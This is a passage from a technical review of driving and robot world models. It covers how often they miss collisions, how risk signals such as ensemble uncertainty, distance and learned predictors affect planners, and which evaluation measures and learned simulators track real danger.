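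The team tested the weighting by prescribing another road user's movement and checking how closely the generated video followed it. The weighting helped, especially with pedestrians. In a related test, a prescribed sideways shift of one metre produced a shift of about 0.96 metres for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians. Such control is useful for generating a crash on request, but to foresee one, the model must predict the other road user's movement itself. The experiment does not show how much the weighting contributes to the 86% recall.

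### How much weight the result can bear

The difference between 9% and 86% on 100 scenes is far too large to be due to chance. The false collision rates are less certain because they come from only 50 clips, so 8% is four clips and 2% is one. The 95% confidence interval for the neutral model's 8% rate runs from about 3% to 19%. Even a false collision rate of a few per cent matters because real collisions are so rare. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model's false collision rate exceeded 1%.

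The calm clips from MM-AU look like the crash videos, so they test whether the model simply predicts a crash whenever it is given dashcam footage. The low rate suggests that it doesn't. But in the crash test, the ego path given to the model may also hint at the crash. The path consists of four positions, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The preprint's maximum rounding error for start times, a twelfth of a second, implies about six frames a second, which would put the first position about 0.8 seconds after the prediction starts. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions therefore appear to fall after the crash.

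A car that has just hit something often stops or changes direction abruptly. The neutral model learned from thousands of crash clips with such paths, so it could have inferred some of the crashes from the path. The team smoothed the paths, which would weaken this clue but might not remove it. Vista and GEM received the same paths but had less chance to learn what they meant. In real planning, candidate paths don't contain this clue.

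The labellers saw the videos in random order and without the models' names, which reduces bias, although they could still have recognised a model by its visual style. The preprint gives no figure for how often two labellers would agree. Each model generated only one video per start, so a model that correctly gave a crash a probability of 50% would miss it about half the time. Each video also started from a single still image, which can't show how fast other vehicles are moving.

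The 100 test scenes and the training crashes come from different videos in the same collection, so the test does not show how the model would do on accidents filmed elsewhere. Vista (2024) and GEM (2025) differ from the neutral model in design as well as training data, so isolating the effect of the crash videos would require training the neutral model without them and repeating the test. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

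### Choosing between two paths

The Wisconsin team then used the models to choose between planned paths in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores paths against recordings of real traffic. The team selected 200 scenes in which one of two driving programs planned a path that scored above 0.9 and the other planned one that scored below 0.2. Choosing with Vista gave an average score of 0.637, choosing with the neutral model gave 0.783, and always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

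These averages imply that Vista picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%, depending on how badly the worse paths scored. The neutral model is clearly better, but it still chooses wrongly in about one scene in five. The test also measures collision prediction only indirectly, because a path in NAVSIM can fail by leaving the drivable area as well as by hitting something. The traffic in NAVSIM follows the recording and does not react to the chosen path.

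A missed collision distorts the progress term as well as the safety terms. Before scoring the candidates, the system generates a future in which the car continues as it is. If that future contains a close approach, the progress term rewards slowing down. If it doesn't, even if only because the model missed the danger, the term rewards distance covered. In one example with a crossing pedestrian, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the neutral model's videos. With Vista's videos, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59.

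That example resembles the team's trials with a Ford research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. In each of six trials, people pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, either in front of a parked vehicle or from behind it. Two trials had snow on the ground. A human drove the van. The team later gave the models ten camera frames from each trial, five from before the crossing and five from when the driver was slowing for the dummy. The models had to choose between braking and continuing, and the driver's action counted as correct.

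| Stage | Vista correct | Neutral world model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model made three errors, all of them needless braking in the last frame before the dummy moved. The candidate paths here did not reveal a crash, so the objection about positions after impact does not apply to this result. The team also had not trained the model on any footage from the van.

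However, the 60 frames come from only six crossings, and frames from the same crossing are not independent. The van travelled at about 2 to 4 metres per second (7 to 14 km/h), and no model controlled it. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, so comparing two paths one after the other takes about 46 seconds.

### Crashes made in a simulator

In *ReSim* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues took examples of bad outcomes from the CARLA simulator rather than from accident videos. They trained a video model on four million driving clips from the web, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. Some of the CARLA clips came from a competent driving program, and others came from a program that chose its steering and speed at random, so it could leave the road or hit something. A second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, scored each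 generated video.

The researchers tested the system on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving programs failed and the other succeeded. Each used alone, the two programs scored 47.7 and 47.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM's scale.

| How the path was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vista's own reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim trained without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim trained with CARLA clips | 74.1 |
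| Always the better path | 94.2 |

Choosing between the two paths with Vista was worse than averaging them. ReSim led Vista by 14.9 points, but only 4.4 of those came from the CARLA clips. The rest came from other differences between the systems, including the scoring method. The CARLA clips also made the model better at following ordinary commands. On a public Waymo dataset that the model had not seen, the gap between commanded and generated paths fell from 1.18 to 0.86. Yang and colleagues did not measure collision recall in the main experiments. Their scores can't be compared directly with the Wisconsin scores because the scenes and driving programs were different.

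Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, let the world model look for trouble itself. Their model, RaWMPC, predicts latent states instead of video and estimates from them the probability of events such as a collision. A planner compares ten candidate action sequences over ten steps and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

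C = Σ ηₖ(−Dₖ + Σ λⱼEₖⱼ)

Dₖ is the progress towards the destination in step k, and Eₖⱼ is the predicted probability of event j. The weight λ is 30 for a collision, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 10 for leaving the lane. If continuing brings the car one metre closer to its destination in the first step but has a 10% chance of a collision, the cost of that step is −1 + 30 × 0.1 = 2. Braking, with 0.2 metres of progress and no risk, has a cost of −0.2, so the planner brakes. The factor ηₖ halves with each step until it reaches one-eighth at the fourth, because later predictions are less reliable. It also gives less weight to later collisions, which the car has more time to avoid.

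The model can start from a small set of safe recordings, from which it learns to predict no violations. It then trains in CARLA. In each round it proposes 50 action sequences and ranks them by predicted penalty. Sometimes it carries out one of those with the lowest penalties, and sometimes one of the five predicted to end worst. By the end of training, about 30% of the sequences are deliberately risky. The results are added to the training data, so the model learns whether the bad outcomes it predicted happened.

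Sun and colleagues tested RaWMPC on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. It scored 88.3 out of 100 and completed 70.5% of the routes. A version trained without the deliberately risky sequences scored 83.9 and completed 61.7%, or about 19 fewer routes. When the researchers raised the share of safe recordings from 10% to 30% and kept the total amount of data fixed, the score fell slightly, to 87.0.

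They also report how well the model predicted collisions:

| Collision with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99% | 52% |
| Vehicle | 84% | 62% |
| Stationary object | 89% | 63% |

These figures, together with overall accuracy of 96% for pedestrian collisions and 91% for vehicle collisions, imply a false collision rate of about 4% for pedestrians and 8% for vehicles. Like the neutral world model, RaWMPC therefore has high recall and a moderate number of false alarms, but it still misses about one in six vehicle collisions.

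These results come from a simulator the model had trained in. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, contain one dangerous situation each, and are partly in towns the systems saw in training. Training on crashes also did not make up for other gaps in the training data. In rain-only tests, RaWMPC scored 53.7 if its training had included rain and 41.4 if it had not. Sun and colleagues leave the transfer to real vehicles for future work.

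### Newer models in ordinary traffic

The Wisconsin preprint does not include the successors to Vista and GEM. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same university department as the survivorship study, tested eleven models on a related question, several of them newer than Vista and GEM. It took 200 moments of ordinary driving from a public dataset, Argoverse 2, and had each model generate 16 futures for each moment. It then measured quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead in the generated videos and in the real one.

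If a model generates each kind of future as often as it would occur in reality, the real outcome is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the model's 16 outcomes. It should then be the lowest or highest in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. A higher share means the real outcome falls outside the model's range too often. The table shows eight of the eleven models and the direction of any clear error in their predicted gap to the vehicle ahead after four seconds.

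| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 futures | Generated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | No clear error |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | No clear error |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 40.6% | Too small |
| DrivingWorld | 42.4% | Too large |
| Epona | 49.5% | Too large |
| Vista | 51.2% | Too small |
| VaViM | 54.5% | Too small |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | No clear error |

Even the best model missed the real outcome more than twice as often as it should have. In one example that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the failure, the vehicle ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of the 16 futures Orbis 2 generated. A planner that prepared for the worst of those futures would still have been unprepared. In all eleven models, the futures were closer to one another than to reality, so generating more of them would help less than it should.

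The errors in the gap to the vehicle ahead are harder to reconcile with general optimism. DrivingWorld and Epona placed that vehicle too far away, which is the dangerous direction, but Vista placed it too close. Vista's two results are compatible because the accident test gave the model a path that led to a crash, while this test gave it no future path and measured everyday traffic. They suggest that Vista's optimism is limited to situations that are about to end in a crash, or to commands that it does not follow, and is not a general tendency to leave too much room.

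### How far collision data corrects the optimism

The best evidence that risky data help comes from the two studies that changed only the data. Adding CARLA clips raised ReSim's selection score by 4.4 points, and adding deliberately risky practice raised RaWMPC's driving score by about the same amount, on a different scale. Both results suggest that gaps in the data cause part of the problem. The improvement in the accident test was far larger, but no similar comparison shows how much of it came from the crash videos.

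Critics of video prediction can also explain why the neutral model generates many more collisions. Kang and colleagues found that video models copy the nearest training case, so a model trained on thousands of crashes could learn that close encounters end in impact without learning to predict which vehicle will reach the crossing point first. Testing the model on near misses would distinguish the two explanations. If two cars pass with a metre to spare, a model that has learned how vehicles move should predict a miss, while one that has learned what crashes look like should predict a collision.

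The Wisconsin tests contain few cases of this kind. The calm clips from MM-AU come from the start of each video, before anything abnormal happens, so a model could predict a crash in every close encounter and still have a low false collision rate on them. The van braked needlessly in the last frame before the dummy moved, which hints slightly at overcaution, but three frames are too few to tell.

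Training on crash data can therefore make a model generate collisions it would otherwise leave out, which helps planners choose better paths, at least in benchmarks and at walking to cycling speed. It is still unknown whether such a model can tell a crash from a near miss, or foresee crashes unlike those in its training data. More crash videos of the same kind would not let the neutral model anticipate a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind, because its only camera faces forward.

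## Which measurements of a world model track danger

Developers usually choose between world models by how realistic their videos look and how accurately they predict recorded data. Training improves these scores on average over all the data, but a planner needs a model that ranks the available actions correctly and exposes the harmful ones. In 2020 Lambert and colleagues called this gap objective mismatch. Because of it, one model can beat another on every reported score and still lead to more collisions.

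Visual quality, prediction error and uncertainty are fairly easy to measure because they require only ordinary recordings. Measuring collision recall requires recordings of crashes, and counting harm in a closed-loop test requires an environment where the machine can crash.

### Realistic video and task success

The usual measure of realism for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to video. A fixed recognition network turns each real or generated clip into a list of numbers. The formula then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

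distance = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower distance is better. The formula compares whole sets of videos and ignores which command each video belongs to. Swapping a model's braking videos with its accelerating videos would leave the distance unchanged, but a planner using them would accelerate when it should brake and brake when it should accelerate. Leaving out a collision that occurs in one clip in 10,000 would also barely change the averages.

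*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-looking video helps a machine complete a task. A program proposes several action sequences, the world model generates the view that would follow each one, and another program picks the best. The machine acts on that choice in a conventional simulator, then plans again. In one task, with 551 trials, a simulated robot moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle.

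| World model | Parameters | Further training with actions | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.5 billion | No | 57.7% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.5 billion | Yes | 61.0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | No | 58.3% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | Yes | 62.6% |
| Runway Gen4 | Not given | No | 64.8% |

After further training on actions and the views that followed them, the small model did better than the much larger Wan 2.1 did without that training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality does not guarantee success and that controllability matters more. They measure controllability by how closely the predicted view resembles the true one, so it is a form of prediction accuracy, and in this task greater accuracy went with better decisions. Further training also teaches a model what the simulator's rooms look like, which could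 raise its controllability score without improving its response to commands. Runway's model is an exception, since it did best despite taking only text commands and having no further training.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that a better FVD means a better simulator. However, the experiment's visual score was the average output of two networks that predict human ratings of images, not FVD.

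In robot manipulation, how much a world model helped depended on the program that proposed the actions. One based on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, succeeded in 44.5% of 200 trials on its own, and the best world model raised this only to 46.5%. The success rate of a weaker program, a diffusion policy, rose from 24.0% to 44.7% with the further-trained Stable Video Diffusion, about the same as the stronger program's rate without a world model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger program gained little because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. *WorldArena* (2026), another robot benchmark, found that the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but improved little on measures specific to robots.

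These benchmarks count completed tasks, not harm. A robot can misidentify a chair without hurting anyone, or reach its goal after hitting a person. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, come closer to measuring danger. They alter a successful action so that it should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip, and check whether the model still predicts success:

optimism bias = P(model predicts success | action really fails)

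This bias is a false-safe rate applied to failed tasks instead of collisions. Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations and concluded that the bias is widespread and that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a model follows actions. But their pilot study gives one model, Happy Horse, a bias of 35.7% in a table and 62.1% in the text. In the same table, the model with the highest visual quality has the lowest bias, which does not fit their conclusion about visual quality.

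### Similar plans from models with different errors

Wang (2026) compared prediction error and uncertainty with actual collisions in the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a flat 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed the obstacles with a 32-beam lidar, which measures distance by laser. Each run ended when the robot hit something, reached the goal or had taken 200 steps.

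Wang trained four world models on the same 200 recorded runs. The first was a recurrent latent model like the one in Dreamer. The second added a learned correction to built-in equations of motion, the third had no built-in equations, and the fourth averaged three copies of the second. The same planner used each model to compare 50 action sequences over ten steps, in 200 runs per model.

| Model | Squared prediction error | Average reward | Runs ending in collision |
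|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Equations with learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The fully learned model had twice the error of the recurrent one but earned nearly the same reward. The ensemble had the second-lowest error and by far the most collisions. Wang ran an equivalence test on the three single models, which ruled out reward differences larger than the chosen margin of 1 unit between any two of them.

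That margin is wide for a safety question. The robot earns 5 for reaching the goal and loses 5 for a collision, so turning 10% of its runs from arrivals into collisions would lower the average reward by about 1. Two models could pass the test even if their collision rates differed by several percentage points.

Adding data also lowered the error without making the robot much safer. When Wang trained the fully learned model on 400 runs instead of 25, its error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

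Wang's explanation is that much of a model's error is the same for every candidate action. Suppose path A has a true cost of 4 and path B a true cost of 5. A model that overestimates both by 3 still prefers A. A model that puts A at 4.8 and B at 4.6 prefers B, even though its average squared error is only 0.4, compared with 9 for the other model. If the unshared parts of the two errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and the true costs differ by Δ, then:

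P(wrong order) ≤ 2σ²/Δ²

This bound does not include the shared error. Wang measured it only in another task, balancing a pendulum with unknown damping, where it was larger than the unshared error for both models tested. Shared errors are harmless only when a planner compares actions. They could still cause a safety filter that checks one action against a fixed limit to approve a dangerous action.

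The navigation result also has a simpler explanation. The planner minimized the predicted distance to the goal plus a small penalty for large movements, with no penalty for obstacles unless Wang added a risk term. Without that term, the planner's objective did not favor avoiding a collision, even if the model predicted it perfectly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about planners that are designed to avoid collisions. Wang also trained policies on imagined reward, as Dreamer does, and their rewards differed by less than 0.4 across the four models. This is better evidence if the imagined reward included the penalty for collisions.

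One response to objective mismatch is to train the model to rank actions correctly. Wang tried this in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the same future for every action. The second used true outcomes from the simulator, but the model's prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the action it ranked highest still differed from the best one 94% of the time.

### More collisions with an uncertainty penalty

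Wang then kept the model and the planner the same and added a risk term R with weight λ. Leaving out the small charge for movement, the cost became:

cost = predicted distance to goal + λR

In one version, R was the model's uncertainty, measured by how much the ensemble's members disagreed. The distance version penalised a path for how close it came to the nearest obstacle, and the time-to-collision version penalised it for how soon the robot would come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. For the remaining version, Wang trained a small network on about 50,000 examples from past runs to predict whether the next step would end in a collision. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

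| Weight λ | Uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang also calculated each signal's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collision case above a randomly chosen safe one. The AUC was 0.60 for uncertainty, 0.97 for the learned predictor and 1.00 for distance, compared with 0.5 for chance. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06.

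According to Wang, the ensemble's predictions about a moving obstacle agree once the lidar has detected it, because its motion is easy to predict. They disagree more in open areas where the model has little data. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore move from open space into a narrow passage that is predictable but close to an obstacle.

The increase from 26% to 34% is less certain than the decreases. It is 16 more collisions in 200 runs, and Wang reports no significance test for it. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles for both sets, so a paired test might give a clearer answer. The 26% starting rate also doesn't match the rate for any of the four models in the first comparison, and Wang doesn't explain why.

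The overall correlation is slightly positive, which suggests that uncertainty is a weak signal of danger here rather than a reversed one. The negative correlation for moving obstacles is hard to interpret because Wang defines closeness as minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, which can never be above zero, but counts a state as near an obstacle when closeness exceeds 0.8.

An ensemble of three is also small. For a single predicted quantity with Gaussian disagreement, the spread estimated from three networks is typically off by about half its true value, and from ten networks by about a quarter. Wang averages disagreement over the whole rollout, which can hide one very uncertain step. UNISafe uses five or ten networks and reacts to the worst step.

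Distance to the nearest obstacle tracks danger well partly because Wang counts a collision whenever the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, which makes this distance almost the same thing as the collision label. The experiment shows that a planner avoids obstacles when its cost function includes their positions, which is useful but unsurprising.

The distance, time-to-collision and learned signals in Wang's paper depend on the world model for the robot's own movement but not for the movement of the obstacles. Wang says that these signals do not require the model to predict where the robot will be, but the paper's appendix says that the program places the robot at its predicted position for each step of a rollout. The program then calculates what the lidar would measure there, with the obstacles fixed where the robot currently observes them. Treating obstacles as fixed may work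 in an arena where none moves faster than 0.6 metres per second, but a car crossing a junction at 15 metres per second would move 15 metres in a second.

The learned predictor is the most interesting alternative for machines that cannot measure danger directly, but its AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain. As Wang describes it, the network receives the robot's position, heading, speeds and action, but not the positions of the obstacles, which differ from run to run. The description may be incomplete, or the data may contain some other clue to the collision.

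Wang's table gives collision rates for the penalties but not how often the robot still reached its goal. A penalty that made the robot reluctant to advance would also reduce collisions. Wang limits the claim to settings where the machine observes only part of its surroundings and a small change can turn a safe action into a collision. Wang says that where a machine can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth, lower prediction error is associated with better planning, and uncertainty penalties work more sensibly.

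### Why latent ensembles miss accumulated error

Ensemble disagreement can also fail to detect the model's own errors. Berger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing local uncertainty, about a single step, from the error accumulated over a whole rollout. Each network in the ensemble predicts what follows from the current imagined state, without any check that this state still matches reality. Suppose a robot is 10 metres along a corridor in the rollout, and all five networks predict that the next step will take it to 11 metres. Their disagreement is zero, even if the real robot is stuck at 6 metres.

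Disagreement between networks warns of error better in models that directly predict physical measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. When such a model starts from an unfamiliar state, its rollouts tend to become unstable, and the networks disagree more as the error grows. In Dreamer-type latent models, this warning fades because the rollouts drift towards familiar states, an effect that Berger and colleagues observed and call an attractor.

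The attractor may also explain why the rollouts overestimated reward, since the robot seemed to be performing well in the familiar states. If so, a planner that subtracted uncertainty from reward would overrate these rollouts, because its reward estimate would be too high and its uncertainty estimate too low.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because Berger and colleagues picked the states with the highest disagreement as their unfamiliar starting states, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This cannot explain the results from familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error in body position kept growing. The comparison with a model of physical measurements is weaker evidence, because it relies on plots of example rollouts from a different version of the running task. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how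 these models learn their latent code. If so, a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to solve it.

### Predicting error and predicting harm

The studies measured different things, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Hansen and Wang's. Hansen and Wang's signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the image accuracy of rollouts over 24 frames on MMBench2's training tasks. Berger and colleagues followed errors in body position over 50 steps, including from unfamiliar starts. Wang compared uncertainty with closeness to an obstacle, which is not an error.

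A signal that accurately predicts a world model's error can still be a poor predictor of harm. If a car is heading for a wall in plain view and the model correctly predicts the impact, the model's error and uncertainty are both close to zero, but the action is dangerous. If the car is driving past trees in the wind, the model may be very uncertain about the leaves and get most of them wrong without any risk to anyone.

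Uncertainty can therefore indicate only dangers that the model may have failed to predict. A planner needs a separate measure for the dangers that the model does predict. UNISafe has both, and the reward in MOPO can already include a penalty for collisions. In Wang's experiment, uncertainty was the only risk term, so the planner had no reason to avoid an obstacle that the model predicted confidently. The result is good evidence against using uncertainty as the only measure of risk. But Wang reports no test that combines uncertainty with a distance check, so the result does not show that adding uncertainty to such a check would do harm.

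A distance check can also fail when the model mispredicts the machine's own movement, as it did for the simulated car on the slippery patch. The clearance calculated from the car's predicted position would then be wrong, even if the lidar had located the obstacle accurately.

### Recall and false alarms when danger is rare

Collision recall measures harm more directly, but it means little without the false collision rate and how often danger occurs. The table applies the rates from the accident-video test to a hypothetical planner that considers 10,000 actions, 100 of which would cause a collision. The middle column uses Vista's rates, and the right column uses the neutral world model's.

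| Outcome | Recall 9%, false collision rate 2% | Recall 86%, false collision rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions detected | 9 | 86 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 91 | 14 |
| False alarms | 198 | 792 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 4.3% | 9.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.1% | 91.9% |

The model that misses 91 collisions has the higher accuracy. The second model misses 14 but raises 594 more false alarms, or about eight for each additional collision it detects. The second model is the better choice if a missed collision is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easy to accept when a false alarm causes only a brief slowdown. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the second model would raise about 780 more false alarms for each additional collision it detected, and the choice would be harder.

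In this example, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,900, because the confidence interval for the 8% rate is wide.

Rarity also affects the check that Wang recommends before a developer uses any risk signal. The developer compares the signal with recorded outcomes and rejects it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65. Dangerous actions are so rare in the example that the warnings of the model with 86% recall fail this check, with a correlation with actual danger of only 0.27 despite an AUC of 0.89. AUC does not depend on how common danger is, so it is better for comparing signals, although it does not measure how many false alarms a machine would raise in use.

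### Measures based on decisions

Good average scores can hide the one error that matters for planning. Suppose a model ranks 50 paths correctly, except that it puts the most dangerous path first instead of last. Its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.88, but the planner picks the most dangerous path.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, propose measuring selection regret, which would expose this error:

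selection regret = U_ref(τ*) − U_ref(τ̂)

Here τ̂ is the path chosen with the world model and τ* is the best feasible path. U_ref is the value of a path according to an independent reference, such as a high-fidelity simulator or a controlled test track. A regret of zero means that the chosen path is as good as the best feasible one, whatever errors the model made about other paths.

They also define a decision-critical error as one that changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which path the planner chooses or whether it allows a path. A 10-centimetre error in a pedestrian's position is not decision-critical if every path stays 5 metres away, but it may be if the planner requires 1 metre of clearance and the true clearance is 95 centimetres.

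Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, propose measures for world models used as safety checkers. The main measures in the two surveys are:

| Measure | What it shows | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Selection regret | How much worse the chosen action is than the best feasible one | Wang and colleagues |
| Hazardous candidates in the top k | Whether dangerous actions appear among those the model rates highest | Wang and colleagues |
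| False-safe and false-unsafe classifications | How often the model wrongly allows or wrongly rejects an action | Wang and colleagues |
| Risk-budget calibration | Whether a planner with a 5% risk limit breaks its safety rule about 5% of the time | Wang and colleagues |
| Candidate-generation recall | How often the list of candidates includes a known safe action | Wang and colleagues |
| Predicted-safe-but-actually-unsafe rate | How often an approved action turns out to be unsafe | Liu and colleagues |
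| Intervention recall | The share of dangerous actions that the checker stops | Liu and colleagues |
| False block rate | The share of safe actions that the checker stops | Liu and colleagues |

Some of these names can refer to more than one calculation. In the example with 9% recall, the model classifies 91 dangerous actions as safe. That is 91% of all dangerous actions but only 0.9% of all the actions it classifies as safe. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the rate of unsafe actions predicted to be safe, so a report needs to include the denominator.

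Candidate-generation recall measures a failure that no improvement to the world model can correct. If every path the planner considers would hit a pedestrian, even a perfect ranking of those paths leads to a collision.

Wang and colleagues recommend a paired-candidate protocol for measuring regret and false-safe predictions, though they don't present it as an established standard. Testers start from one situation and compare how the world model and the independent reference evaluate the same list of actions. The protocol depends on the reference being right where the model is wrong. If the reference is a simulator that leaves out ice, and the world model was trained without any examples of ice, both would rate the same fast approach to an icy bend as safe, and the comparison would miss the error.

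Liu and colleagues propose that testers record the predicted future, the safety decision and the executed outcome together for every test. They said in July 2026 that no public benchmark provides such records. The accident-video test compares predicted collisions with real ones, but no safety checker made a decision in those drives, so the test provides only part of this record.

Agreement about which actions or policies are better does not guarantee that the predicted risks are right. *ProWorld* (2026), which introduced a world model for testing robot policies, reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The fitted line is:

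predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

On this line, a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 10% of the time. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the figure was 18%, although the correlation was already 0.93. The ranking was good both times, but anyone judging whether a policy's failure rate was acceptable would have underestimated that rate for the worst policies.

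Counting collisions in a closed-loop test avoids many of these problems because it measures the harm itself. But it measures the whole machine, not just the world model. In Wang's experiment, the collision rate ranged from 1% to 34% with the same world model, depending only on the planner's risk term. Estimating the rate precisely also takes many runs. The 1% rate is two collisions in 200 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting collision counts with the amount of exposure, the severity of each event and the share of tasks completed, since a robot that stops whenever it meets an obstacle would have few collisions but complete few tasks.

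## Whether tests inside a learned simulator are evidence of safety

A closed-loop test measures harm directly only if the test environment produces a collision whenever the real world would. In a learned simulator, the world model generates everything that follows an action, so the test can miss a crash each time the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. Developers still have good reasons to test policies this way, and some evidence suggests that learned simulators can distinguish better policies from worse ones. It is much harder to show that a policy that rarely crashes in such a simulator will rarely crash on the road.

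### Testing dangers that nobody can stage

Collisions are rare and unsafe to stage, so developers usually have to simulate them. In a conventional simulator, engineers have to build every object and work out how it moves, which is especially difficult for people and soft materials. A world model can instead generate a dangerous scene from an image or a written description.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, an interactive world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's driving, the road layout and the other road users, and change the weather with a written instruction. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a truck blocking the road and an elephant. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether a car that yielded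 could safely have gone ahead.

Waymo says this creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but the announcement gives no figures on the simulator's accuracy. It doesn't compare simulated drives with real ones or report how often the simulator reproduces a known crash. The videos show that the model can generate an elephant in the road, but they don't show that it would react to the car as a real elephant would. Waymo may have unpublished figures on these points.

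GAIA-3, a driving world model with 15 billion parameters from the British company Wayve, can generate dangerous variations of ordinary scenes. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that early studies found that simulated tests closely matched real driving, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. EVMagz, a trade site, describes the early tests as internal. A lower rejection rate means that developers discard fewer generated tests, but the remaining tests may still predict crashes incorrectly. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

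### Robot policies in a Veo simulator

Robotics researchers have published more detailed evidence, because they can run the same policy in the simulator and on a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the robot moved. The policy chose a movement, Veo generated the resulting images, and the policy responded to them. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

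The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Their experiments included more than 1,600 trials on real robots in total. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would reduce success most, followed by a changed background. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If this was calculated from only the four kinds of change tested, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to almost 1, so the correlation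 alone is weak evidence.

They also reported a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06 for this test. This measure shows how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies or conditions. If the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order, vᵢⱼ is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 50%, 60% and 90% and the simulator swaps the two weaker ones, the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07.

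*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Its world model predicted the results of six robot policies in 90 matched sessions each, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. But this test was easier than a closed-loop one, because the model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies did not have to respond to generated images.

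### Dangers found and dangers missed

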